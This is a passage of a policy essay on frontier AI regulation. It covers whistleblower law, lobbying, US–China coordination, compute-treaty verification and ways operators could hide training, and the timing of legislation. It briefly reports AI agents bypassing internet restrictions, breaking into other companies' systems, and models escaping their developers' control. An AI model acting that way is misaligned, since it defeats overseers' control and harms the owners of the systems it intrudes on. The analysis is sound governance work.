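Employees are the most likely to know when a company breaks its own rules, so protecting them is a cheap way to make detection more likely. Suppose inspectors would catch one violation in ten, and 20 employees know about it. If each employee independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Combined with inspections, this raises the chance of detection from 10 per cent to about 68 per cent, and the fine needed to deter the violation falls from ten times the company's gain to about one and a half times.

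The employees would not really decide independently, because they share managers, friends and often a large financial interest in the company's success. Better detection also can't make up for a fine that is too small. If rushing gains a company $50 million, a $1 million fine won't deter it even if the state catches every violation.

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously inside the company, and Morrison Foerster (2025) says they must send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. Every year, developers must tell the employees responsible for managing serious risks what their rights are. Wilson Sonsini adds that employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal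 fees, so they can enforce this part of the law without the Attorney General.

However, the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's protections shortly before the final vote, even though they may do some of the testing and security work. Illinois copied California's protections, but New York's RAISE Act has none, according to DLA Piper (2026).

The trade associations argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that engineers often disagree about which experiments are risky. The Institute for Security and Technology considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest parts of an AI law to write, because other industries have well-tested models. But it agrees that vague terms such as "severe risk" would make the protection hard to enforce. The simplest solution is to protect anyone who reports to the regulator in good faith, even if the danger turns out to be small.

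Congress could also pay whistleblowers for useful reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. Thirty per cent of California's maximum fine would be $300,000, which may not tempt an employee whose shares are worth millions, so the fines would also need to be larger.

### Whether competition really makes companies careless

Aviation offers some evidence against the game's pessimistic prediction. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a 2020 study of AI adoption in aviation by Will Hunt, based partly on industry interviews. Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety, and some early signs of a gentle "race to the top". Companies were trying AI first in less critical jobs, such as planning routes and predicting when parts would need maintenance. When an Airbus advertisement implied that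 its aeroplanes were safer than Boeing's, airlines feared that passengers would lose confidence in flying, and complained so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

But aircraft manufacturers already have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a plane, so Hunt's findings are better evidence about competition under strong safety laws than about competition without them. Passengers also punish the whole industry for a crash, whereas a chatbot's customers may not know or care that an unreleased model escaped. Even with these pressures, Boeing hurried the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus.

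Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits the game closely. The company had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was unusually committed to safety, so its decision is fairly strong evidence that a voluntary promise to stop will not last if rivals make no such promise.

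Later in 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. The same month Anthropic said it had suspended external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and using its most capable models with tools, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions.

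If the payoffs had been those in the table, neither company would have paused while its rivals kept working. The most likely explanation is that the payoffs had changed. After agents had broken into other companies' systems, another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or harsh new laws, so continuing had become riskier. The pauses also show that some executives care about safety for its own sake. But most of the pauses were short and they followed actual incidents, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop for months because of a danger it only suspected.

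The US government also forced a pause in June, when it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Because the suspension was imposed, it is not evidence of self-restraint, and unlike a general law, it bound only one competitor.

### Who shapes the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for binding federal law and tried to influence its contents. Critics suspect large developers want rules that only they can afford to follow, so that smaller rivals can't compete. ARI and its allies distrust rules written by companies partly because some developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

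Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's own framework would apply only to the largest developers. If large developers mainly wanted to exclude rivals, one would expect them to ask for laws that covered small companies. During the passage of SB 53, the legislature also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted medium-sized companies from those duties.

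The trade associations, whose members include some of the largest technology companies, objected to exempting small developers. They said that a small company could build a dangerous model and gave DeepSeek as an example. Removing the exemption would have burdened their members' smaller rivals, but the argument was sound, and California's expert commission had made it earlier.

The direct cost of compliance is unlikely to keep many companies out of frontier AI development. With chips at $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1 per cent. Delays could do more harm, since a 60-day review hurts a start-up with one product more than a company with dozens. The Institute for Security and Technology describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for start-ups that reach the frontier, and says that the effect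 depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

Developers who publish their models' files for anyone to run have a better reason to worry, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers or monitor how people use them. A law that required both would in effect ban this kind of release for the most capable models. Such a ban could be justified, because a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a real problem. But companies that sell access to their own models would benefit from it, so legislators should ask for evidence from people who do not stand to gain.

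There is more evidence that lobbying weakens the rules for everyone. In its last set of amendments to SB 53, the legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and let developers keep their risk assessments of internal models from the public. The official analysis does not record who asked for each change, though the trade associations welcomed the recent amendments as improvements. Even the original $10 million fine would have been less than five hours' revenue for the company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

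OpenAI's federal proposal would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators couldn't block a model, and the company could release it if they missed their deadline. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a judge could stop a model, and developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would still have a reason to please the developers paying them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

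Company proposals can still be useful, because developers know things about their models that officials don't. Company influence may be a greater danger after a law passes, when someone has to write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods for measuring AI-driven AI research with the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines such a measure decides what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law could become an industry regime in practice. It recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say over their wording. American agencies must normally publish a draft of any binding rule, invite comments and explain their decision. This takes time, but it would let small developers and safety researchers challenge a test that suited only the largest companies.

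## Why one country's law is not enough, and what an agreement would need

American officials can enforce even carefully written rules only on people and companies within reach of American courts. A dangerous model could still appear in three ways.

An American developer could avoid a licensing law by training its models abroad. Training needs a large data centre, but the developer can rent one, and its engineers can control the run from another continent. According to Lau and colleagues, Chinese developers have already rented time in overseas data centres on the best American chips, which US export rules kept out of China. An American company that moved its training abroad would probably still want American customers, so Congress could discourage the move by applying the law to anyone who sells in the United States, wherever they train.

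A foreign rival could also carry on developing AI. In the two-developer game, a law that bound only one developer still lowered the total risk, but it did not reduce the risk from the other.

Or somebody could copy the model. A trained model is a set of files, and Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that using a model takes far less computing than building it. If a company in one country publishes the files of a powerful model, other countries gain little by forbidding their own companies to release an equally powerful one. Theft could have the same effect. Safeguards trained into the model wouldn't help much, because anyone with the files can remove those safeguards through further training (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). Congress can require American developers to protect their files from theft, but it can't require this of developers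 elsewhere.

### What one large market can impose

A country with many rich customers can influence companies far outside its borders. After the European Union adopted its privacy law, the GDPR, in 2016, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft followed the EU's policy to keep their European customers. Trager and colleagues say the law affected company policies and regulation in at least 120 countries. The United States could similarly bar anyone, including a Chinese developer, from selling access there to a frontier model that had not passed an audit. But this would not affect a model that its developer never tried to sell in the United States, or one that a foreign government built for itself.

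The supply of chips gives the United States more power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the United States and a few allies agree, they can largely decide who gets the best AI chips.

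The United States has used this power inconsistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, which was not its best chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent and Alibaba, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, were to get 225,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that Chinese owners had 1.12 million frontier AI chips, so the approved sales could have raised that number by almost 80 per cent. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China wants to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI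 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Enforcement has also been slow. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule against overseas rental until 16 November 2026. It took even longer to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026. Members of Congress want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

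Even perfect enforcement of these controls would not make Chinese developers more careful. The controls exist to keep China behind, so a Chinese company can't get better chips by improving its safeguards. If the United States wanted to use chips to promote safety, it would have to offer them to countries that met a safety standard.

Cloud companies could do some of the checking. Ansari describes proposals to make them identify their customers, as banks do, and keep records of large computing jobs. Training is fairly easy to check this way, because few customers rent thousands of chips for months. Everyday use of models is much harder to check, because it involves huge numbers of small automated requests. These checks would also miss any developer that owns its chips.

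### The parts of an agreement

An international agreement would have to start with a shared account of the risk, because no government will give up something valuable to prevent an event it thinks is imaginary. Governments would have to agree on which catastrophes they want to prevent, even if they disagree about how likely those are. Loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics are good candidates, because either would also harm the country that caused it.

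Countries then need common standards, so that "tested" means the same in Beijing as in Washington. With common standards, each country can accept the others' test results, as members of the aviation body ICAO accept one another's certificates. This mutual recognition avoids duplicate tests, but it can spread one regulator's mistake to other countries, as it did with the 737 MAX.

Each party also needs treaty verification, a way to check that the others are keeping their promises, and defection has to have consequences. Without consequences, a country that catches another cheating learns only that it is falling behind. Countries also need a reason to join. A country with no frontier developers would be giving up the chance to have an unregulated one, and in return it might want access to safe models, a supply of chips or a say in the standards.

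### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues have a detailed proposal that covers most of these parts. It works in six steps.

1. Countries with leading developers set up regulators at home, and help other countries to set up similar ones by sharing information and experts.
2. They agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence.
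3. They create an International AI Organization. It turns the minimum standards into detailed ones and checks whether each country has put them into law and is able to enforce them. It certifies countries, and leaves companies and models to the national regulators.
4. Members ban imports of goods if an uncertified country's AI played a part in the supply chain.
5. Members stop exporting chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.
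6. After some notice, the organisation makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

The last step discourages countries from leaving others to bear the cost of punishing a violator, as they are usually tempted to do. A country that kept trading with the violator would lose its own certificate, so members would have to collude to avoid enforcing the agreement.

The plan also offers something to most countries. Poorer ones could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them and get help using safe AI. Countries with frontier developers would not have to let foreign inspectors into those companies, because their own regulators would monitor them. This matters because, as Trager and colleagues note, some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn nuclear secrets.

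There is some evidence that international rules are more effective when tied to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. China already accepts such an arrangement in aviation, where it recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

However, the import ban looks much harder to apply now than it did in 2023. So many companies use AI in their work that a ban on goods made with an uncertified country's AI could stop most trade with that country. Few governments would do this to China. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be more realistic but a weaker threat.

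The proposal also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that progress there would be slower. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security also recur in the national laws it covers. A government could therefore keep its certificate while its army trained a model that no civilian company would be allowed to build.

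### International inspectors, or a halt

An inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would deal better with a government that breaks the rules itself. The IAEA sends its own inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it can refer violations to the United Nations Security Council.

Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for AI. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept full inspections, and an AI inspectorate would be pointless if it exempted the United States and China. Both countries can also veto Security Council resolutions. Computing power is harder to police than nuclear material because it has many more ordinary uses, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out. Inspectors can also miss undeclared work.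 Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that agreed to grant them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a much stricter treaty, which would halt dangerous development. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, members would move their AI chips into monitored sites, where cameras and sensors would record what the chips did and inspectors could examine them. If inspectors could not tell whether some chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off. Chip factories would have to stop production if inspectors could not track their output.

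| | Certification of countries | Nuclear-style inspectorate | Halt above a compute limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it restricts | Civilian AI that falls below minimum standards | Whatever the members agree to give up | All training above the limit |
| Who checks developers | National regulators | International inspectors | International inspectors, with constant monitoring of chips |
| Main sanction | Loss of trade | Referral to the Security Council | Shutting down the chips |
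| Main weakness | A government that breaks the rules itself | Undeclared sites, and vetoes | Undeclared sites, which become more useful as training gets cheaper |

A halt is the only one of the three that could work without a test of whether a model is safe, because inspectors would only have to measure the amount of computing. But it needs the most demanding treaty verification.

### Finding the chips

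Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking that known chips are not used to break the rules. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention had gone to monitoring known chips.

New chips are the easiest to control because so few companies can make them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. Factories for frontier AI chips are currently too large and complicated to build in secret. As a last resort, governments could stop production altogether.

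The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It matched 15.7 million chips to a company that owns them, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for big sites, so governments with spies and legal powers could presumably find many more.

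Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site of that size holds about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month and California's threshold of 10^26 in about nine and a half months. A country could therefore train a model that counts as frontier under California's law at a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

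People may notice secret data centres that satellites miss. A data centre needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, and any of them might talk. As with employees who report violations, the chance of a report depends on how many people know. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret site in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent with 200 people but only 10 per cent with ten. These numbers are invented, and workers in an authoritarian state may be much too frightened to report anything. The proposed halt treaty suggests that national leaders could help by presenting such reports as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

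### Checking what the chips are doing

At a known site, inspectors must check whether the operator is telling the truth about how it uses the chips. Training a model draws power in a different pattern from ordinary use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that programs using measurements such as power and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

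Even with that accuracy, most alarms would probably be false, because secret training should be rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 computing jobs are secretly training runs, and the program classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs but also raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Inspectors would need a second method to identify the real ones. The paper found no published study that measured the rate of false alarms for monitoring based on power alone.

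Operators can also disguise undeclared training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a site's power meter would record with and without it. Power supplies, wiring and energy storage between the chips and the meter can smooth out some of the fluctuations that would reveal the training. An operator could presumably smooth out more of them by adding batteries.

Sensors closer to the chips avoid some of this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current that Nvidia H200 chips drew during training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work. Some recordings included training hidden inside supposedly ordinary use. This is the right kind of experiment, because a method that works on honest operators may fail on those who hide their training.

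Inspectors could also estimate from power readings how much computing a site had done, and check that the operator's declared jobs added up to the same amount. At a site with 100,000 chips, even a 1 per cent uncertainty in the estimate could let the operator hide the work of 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, which is more than the EU's threshold.

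To test whether the records are true, inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and see whether they get the same result. They could also attach devices to the network cables to record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* has only a schematic design for such a device so far. Building the monitoring into the chips could give the most precise records, but the halt treaty's drafters doubt that current chips would withstand tampering by a government.

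*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups these methods into six layers: features inside the chip, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, at least for work that uses thousands of chips for months. The table shows how far along the main methods are.

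| Method | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking chip production | New chips that never reach a monitored site | Chips sold before tracking began | Feasible now, but needs an agreed register |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Sites below about 10 megawatts; what any site is doing | In use |
| Power sensors | Undeclared training at a known site | Disguised training; unknown sites | Needs research, especially on false alarms |
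| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Chips without a tap | Early designs |
| Repeating declared work | False training records | Work that nobody declared | Needs trusted computers and protection against faked data |
| Features inside chips | What software each chip ran | Older or sabotaged chips | Some features exist, but governments could probably defeat them |
| On-site inspections | Extra chips, altered equipment | Sites that inspectors don't know about | Long used in arms control |
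| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams | Available now |

The methods that depend on people could start with little preparation. A determined government could probably evade the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress, which is likely to take years. Baker and colleagues want pilot projects and independent teams that try to defeat each method, and a government could fund both without waiting for a treaty.

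Treaty verification also creates risks. Inspectors could steal a company's secrets, and anyone able to switch off a country's chips remotely would have enormous power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that power. They add that evidence that a country obeyed a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer.

### Why compute limits weaken

More efficient training would weaken a treaty's compute limit just as it weakens California's. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, then in two years about 1,100 chips could train, in the same time, a model that now takes 10,000 chips nine and a half months. Those chips would use about one megawatt, far too little for satellites to find reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a developer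 could also divide the work among several small sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become unmanageable before the other two jobs do. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then inspectors would have to monitor many more sites, including ones with harmless uses.

A limit on training also does not cover the computing a model uses afterwards. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 operations of training if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can work for longer on each answer. The smaller training run would take 100 chips about nine and a half months.

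Counting chips still has some use. A model that runs for a long time before answering needs a lot of computing power each time someone uses it, so a country that wanted to run millions of copies would still need large data centres. But a treaty would also have to cover how members use chips after training. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling this use and found that fifteen rely on technology already used commercially. None was adequate against a capable government that wanted to cheat.

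A treaty could restrict research to try to slow the discovery of methods that need less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including measures to find secret projects and to monitor organisations that do high-risk work. But research is harder to observe than a data centre, and restricting it would intrude on many more people. A halt based only on computing would therefore gain time, but probably less each year.

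### Where coordination stands

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to economic benefits, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

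A network of national AI institutes, formed in 2024, has run joint tests of models. These tests are a useful step towards common standards, but China was not among the network's founding members. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel may help produce a shared account of the risk. None of these bodies can inspect a developer or punish a country.

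The talks between the United States and China may matter more. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The governments did not say which incidents would justify using the channel, what they would tell each other or when the channel would open, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

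Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would first each need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Congress has not yet required developers to report such incidents to the federal government, so a national reporting law would also help the channel work.

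On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

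The military agreement is welcome, but neither side has explained how it would check whether a human had made a particular decision. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting, though it said the Chinese account also promised more cooperation on AI. China had threatened countermeasures that week over the new American chip restrictions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

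### Whether the United States and China could agree

There are good reasons to think a serious agreement is out of reach. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so a freeze would lock China into second place. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

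An agreement might also be worse than none if only one side kept it. Journalists, courts and employees could expose an American violation, while the Chinese government can suppress all three. If AI gave a decisive military advantage, one successful secret project could matter more than a few hidden missiles. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then violated it for years with an enormous secret weapons programme. China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons, so the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are an imperfect guide to how it would behave.

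In arms control, rivals don't have to trust each other if they choose limits they can check. The 1972 biological weapons treaty had no inspections, but another treaty that year limited missile defences, which satellites could see. In 1983, American intelligence found a large Soviet radar in a place the treaty did not allow, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The superpowers' 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to tell from earthquakes. China has also accepted intrusive checks as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit industrial plants.

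By this reasoning, the United States and China could agree now to report incidents to each other, protect model files from thieves and share methods for testing whether a model would help to make a biological weapon. Each country would benefit from most of these measures even if the other cheated. Sharing test methods needs some care, because a detailed test for dangerous knowledge can reveal some of that knowledge.

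An agreement to test large models before release would be somewhat riskier, but it could survive some cheating. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have about 0.05 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. It would be a minor competitor while the leading developers kept working openly, but under a complete halt it could be the most advanced AI project in the world. The argument that China would exploit an agreement is therefore much stronger against a halt than against common safety rules, at least until inspectors can find small sites.

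That could change if a disaster, or a narrow escape, convinced both governments that they were in danger. Baker and colleagues point out that the superpowers cooperated deeply and fairly quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the 1963 test ban less than ten months later. But scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect nuclear tests, so the negotiators already knew which kinds of test they could check.

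## What to build first: the order and timing of legislation

Unlike the negotiators of the 1963 test ban, legislators seldom know beforehand what they will be able to verify. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described their usual position, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government could change how it develops cheaply but can't foresee the harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

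Waiting is also politically risky. Skladany points out in *Adaptive AI Laws* that delay gives a new technology time to create billionaires who can then capture the regulators.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong. This is harder to do with frontier AI. He assumed that people understand a technology better as it ages, but developers replace their models every few months, so much of what regulators learn about one model may not hold for the next. Meanwhile, dependence on AI keeps growing.

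### Steamboats

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within eleven weeks. District judges were to appoint inspectors to confirm that each boat's hull was sound and its boilers safe. The Act did not define "safe" or say how many lifeboats were needed to meet its requirement for "suitable" ones, so a boat that failed in one port might pass in the next.

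The judges knew little about boilers. Most people who did know about them had a financial interest in building steamboats, which disqualified them. (AI agencies have a similar problem with experts who own shares in developers.)

Groundwork improves a law only if legislators use it. By 1838, the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had spent years studying boiler explosions, partly with federal money, and had published its findings along with a draft law. Congress could have written a better law that year, but it ignored most of the Institute's recommendations.

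In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire after racing a rival down the Hudson. It was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a new law 33 days later. Senator John Davis had been working on the bill before the fire, which helped Congress act even faster than it had in 1838 and write a much better law.

The 1852 Act listed the permitted boiler materials, set the number of lifeboats, and required pilots and engineers to have licences. It put nine supervising inspectors over the local ones. Inspectors also had to test each boiler by filling it with water and pumping up the pressure. Water stores very little energy when compressed, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding. Two inspectors testing the same boiler would normally agree on the result, and nobody has a comparable test for a frontier model.

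Surviving death counts are incomplete and not adjusted for traffic, but they suggest that boiler explosions on the western rivers killed more than 1,000 people in 1848–1852 and fewer than 300 in 1854–1858. Then in April 1865 the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis while carrying more than 2,400 people, many times its legal capacity. Over 1,700 died, more than the Act had apparently saved in 1854–1858. The rules were adequate by then, but local officials enforced them unevenly. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service, 33 years after it first tried to regulate steamboats.

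The weak steamboat law of 1838 does not seem to have protected many passengers, but it may have made later laws easier to pass because it established that Congress could regulate steamboats.

### The European Union's timetable

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems mainly by their use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators had to add one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations.

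| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks Europe's standards bodies for technical standards, due in April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| July 2026 | An amending law postpones the high-risk duties |
| August 2026 | The Commission can start enforcing the duties for general-purpose models |
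| December 2027 | New start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The high-risk duties depended on the technical standards, because the Act says only in general terms that a system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The standards bodies missed their deadline, and most standards were still unfinished as the start date for the duties approached. The postponement of these duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied.

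Companies that prepared early could have waited another 16 months to spend the money. Those that did nothing had guessed correctly that the deadline would move, and some of them will probably make the same guess about the next one.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models did start on time, because they required less groundwork. They rely on a code of practice, which took less than a year to write because it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Even so, more than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the date it could first enforce anything against a frontier developer.

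### Eighteen months of progress

Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 22.6 times in that period. If the best model at enactment could complete a 10-hour task, the best model available when the duties began could complete a task of about 226 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

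The doubling time is very uncertain. METR's data for 2019–2025 gave about seven months, while its January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. The table shows how much the difference matters.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 23 times |
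| 7 months | 1.3 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |

Future progress may not match any of these rows. It could slow if developers run short of chips or money, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can easily tell which row applies now.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. The tests mostly involve writing software, and a model that can work 23 times longer on a program isn't 23 times more likely to escape or to help a terrorist. The danger could rise by less than that if safeguards improve, or by much more if the model gains some critical ability, such as defeating its developer's monitoring. The arithmetic is mainly useful for warning the people writing the rules that a test designed when the bill passes may be far too easy by the time anyone has to take it.

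California could act faster. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a state law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, but with few votes to spare, which Wiblin expects would make it harder to pass the strongest rules. The governor could instead call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

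He wants the state to hurry because he thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. If he is right, an ordinary California law would come too late. But his forecast is at the early end of what informed people expect, and a legislature that relied on it would lose most of its drafting time.

### Laws that can change

Several legal devices could help a statute keep up with AI, but each makes the law harder for companies to predict or for voters to control.

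Delegating to an agency, as Congress did with the FAA, is the oldest approach. The FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing private verification organisations to judge whether the largest developers have adequate safety plans. The Foundation for American Innovation favours this because the technical details stay out of the statute and can change as practice improves. But a developer can't tell from the statute what it has to do, and voters can't remove a private verifier that gets it wrong. Delegation also has to be explicit. Since 2024 American courts have interpreted ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so a vague grant of power invites lawsuits.

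A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would keep more control in Congress. It would require the Energy Department to begin testing frontier models within 90 days of enactment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Elected politicians would remain responsible for the definition, but they would have to find time to vote on it again whenever cheaper training made it obsolete.

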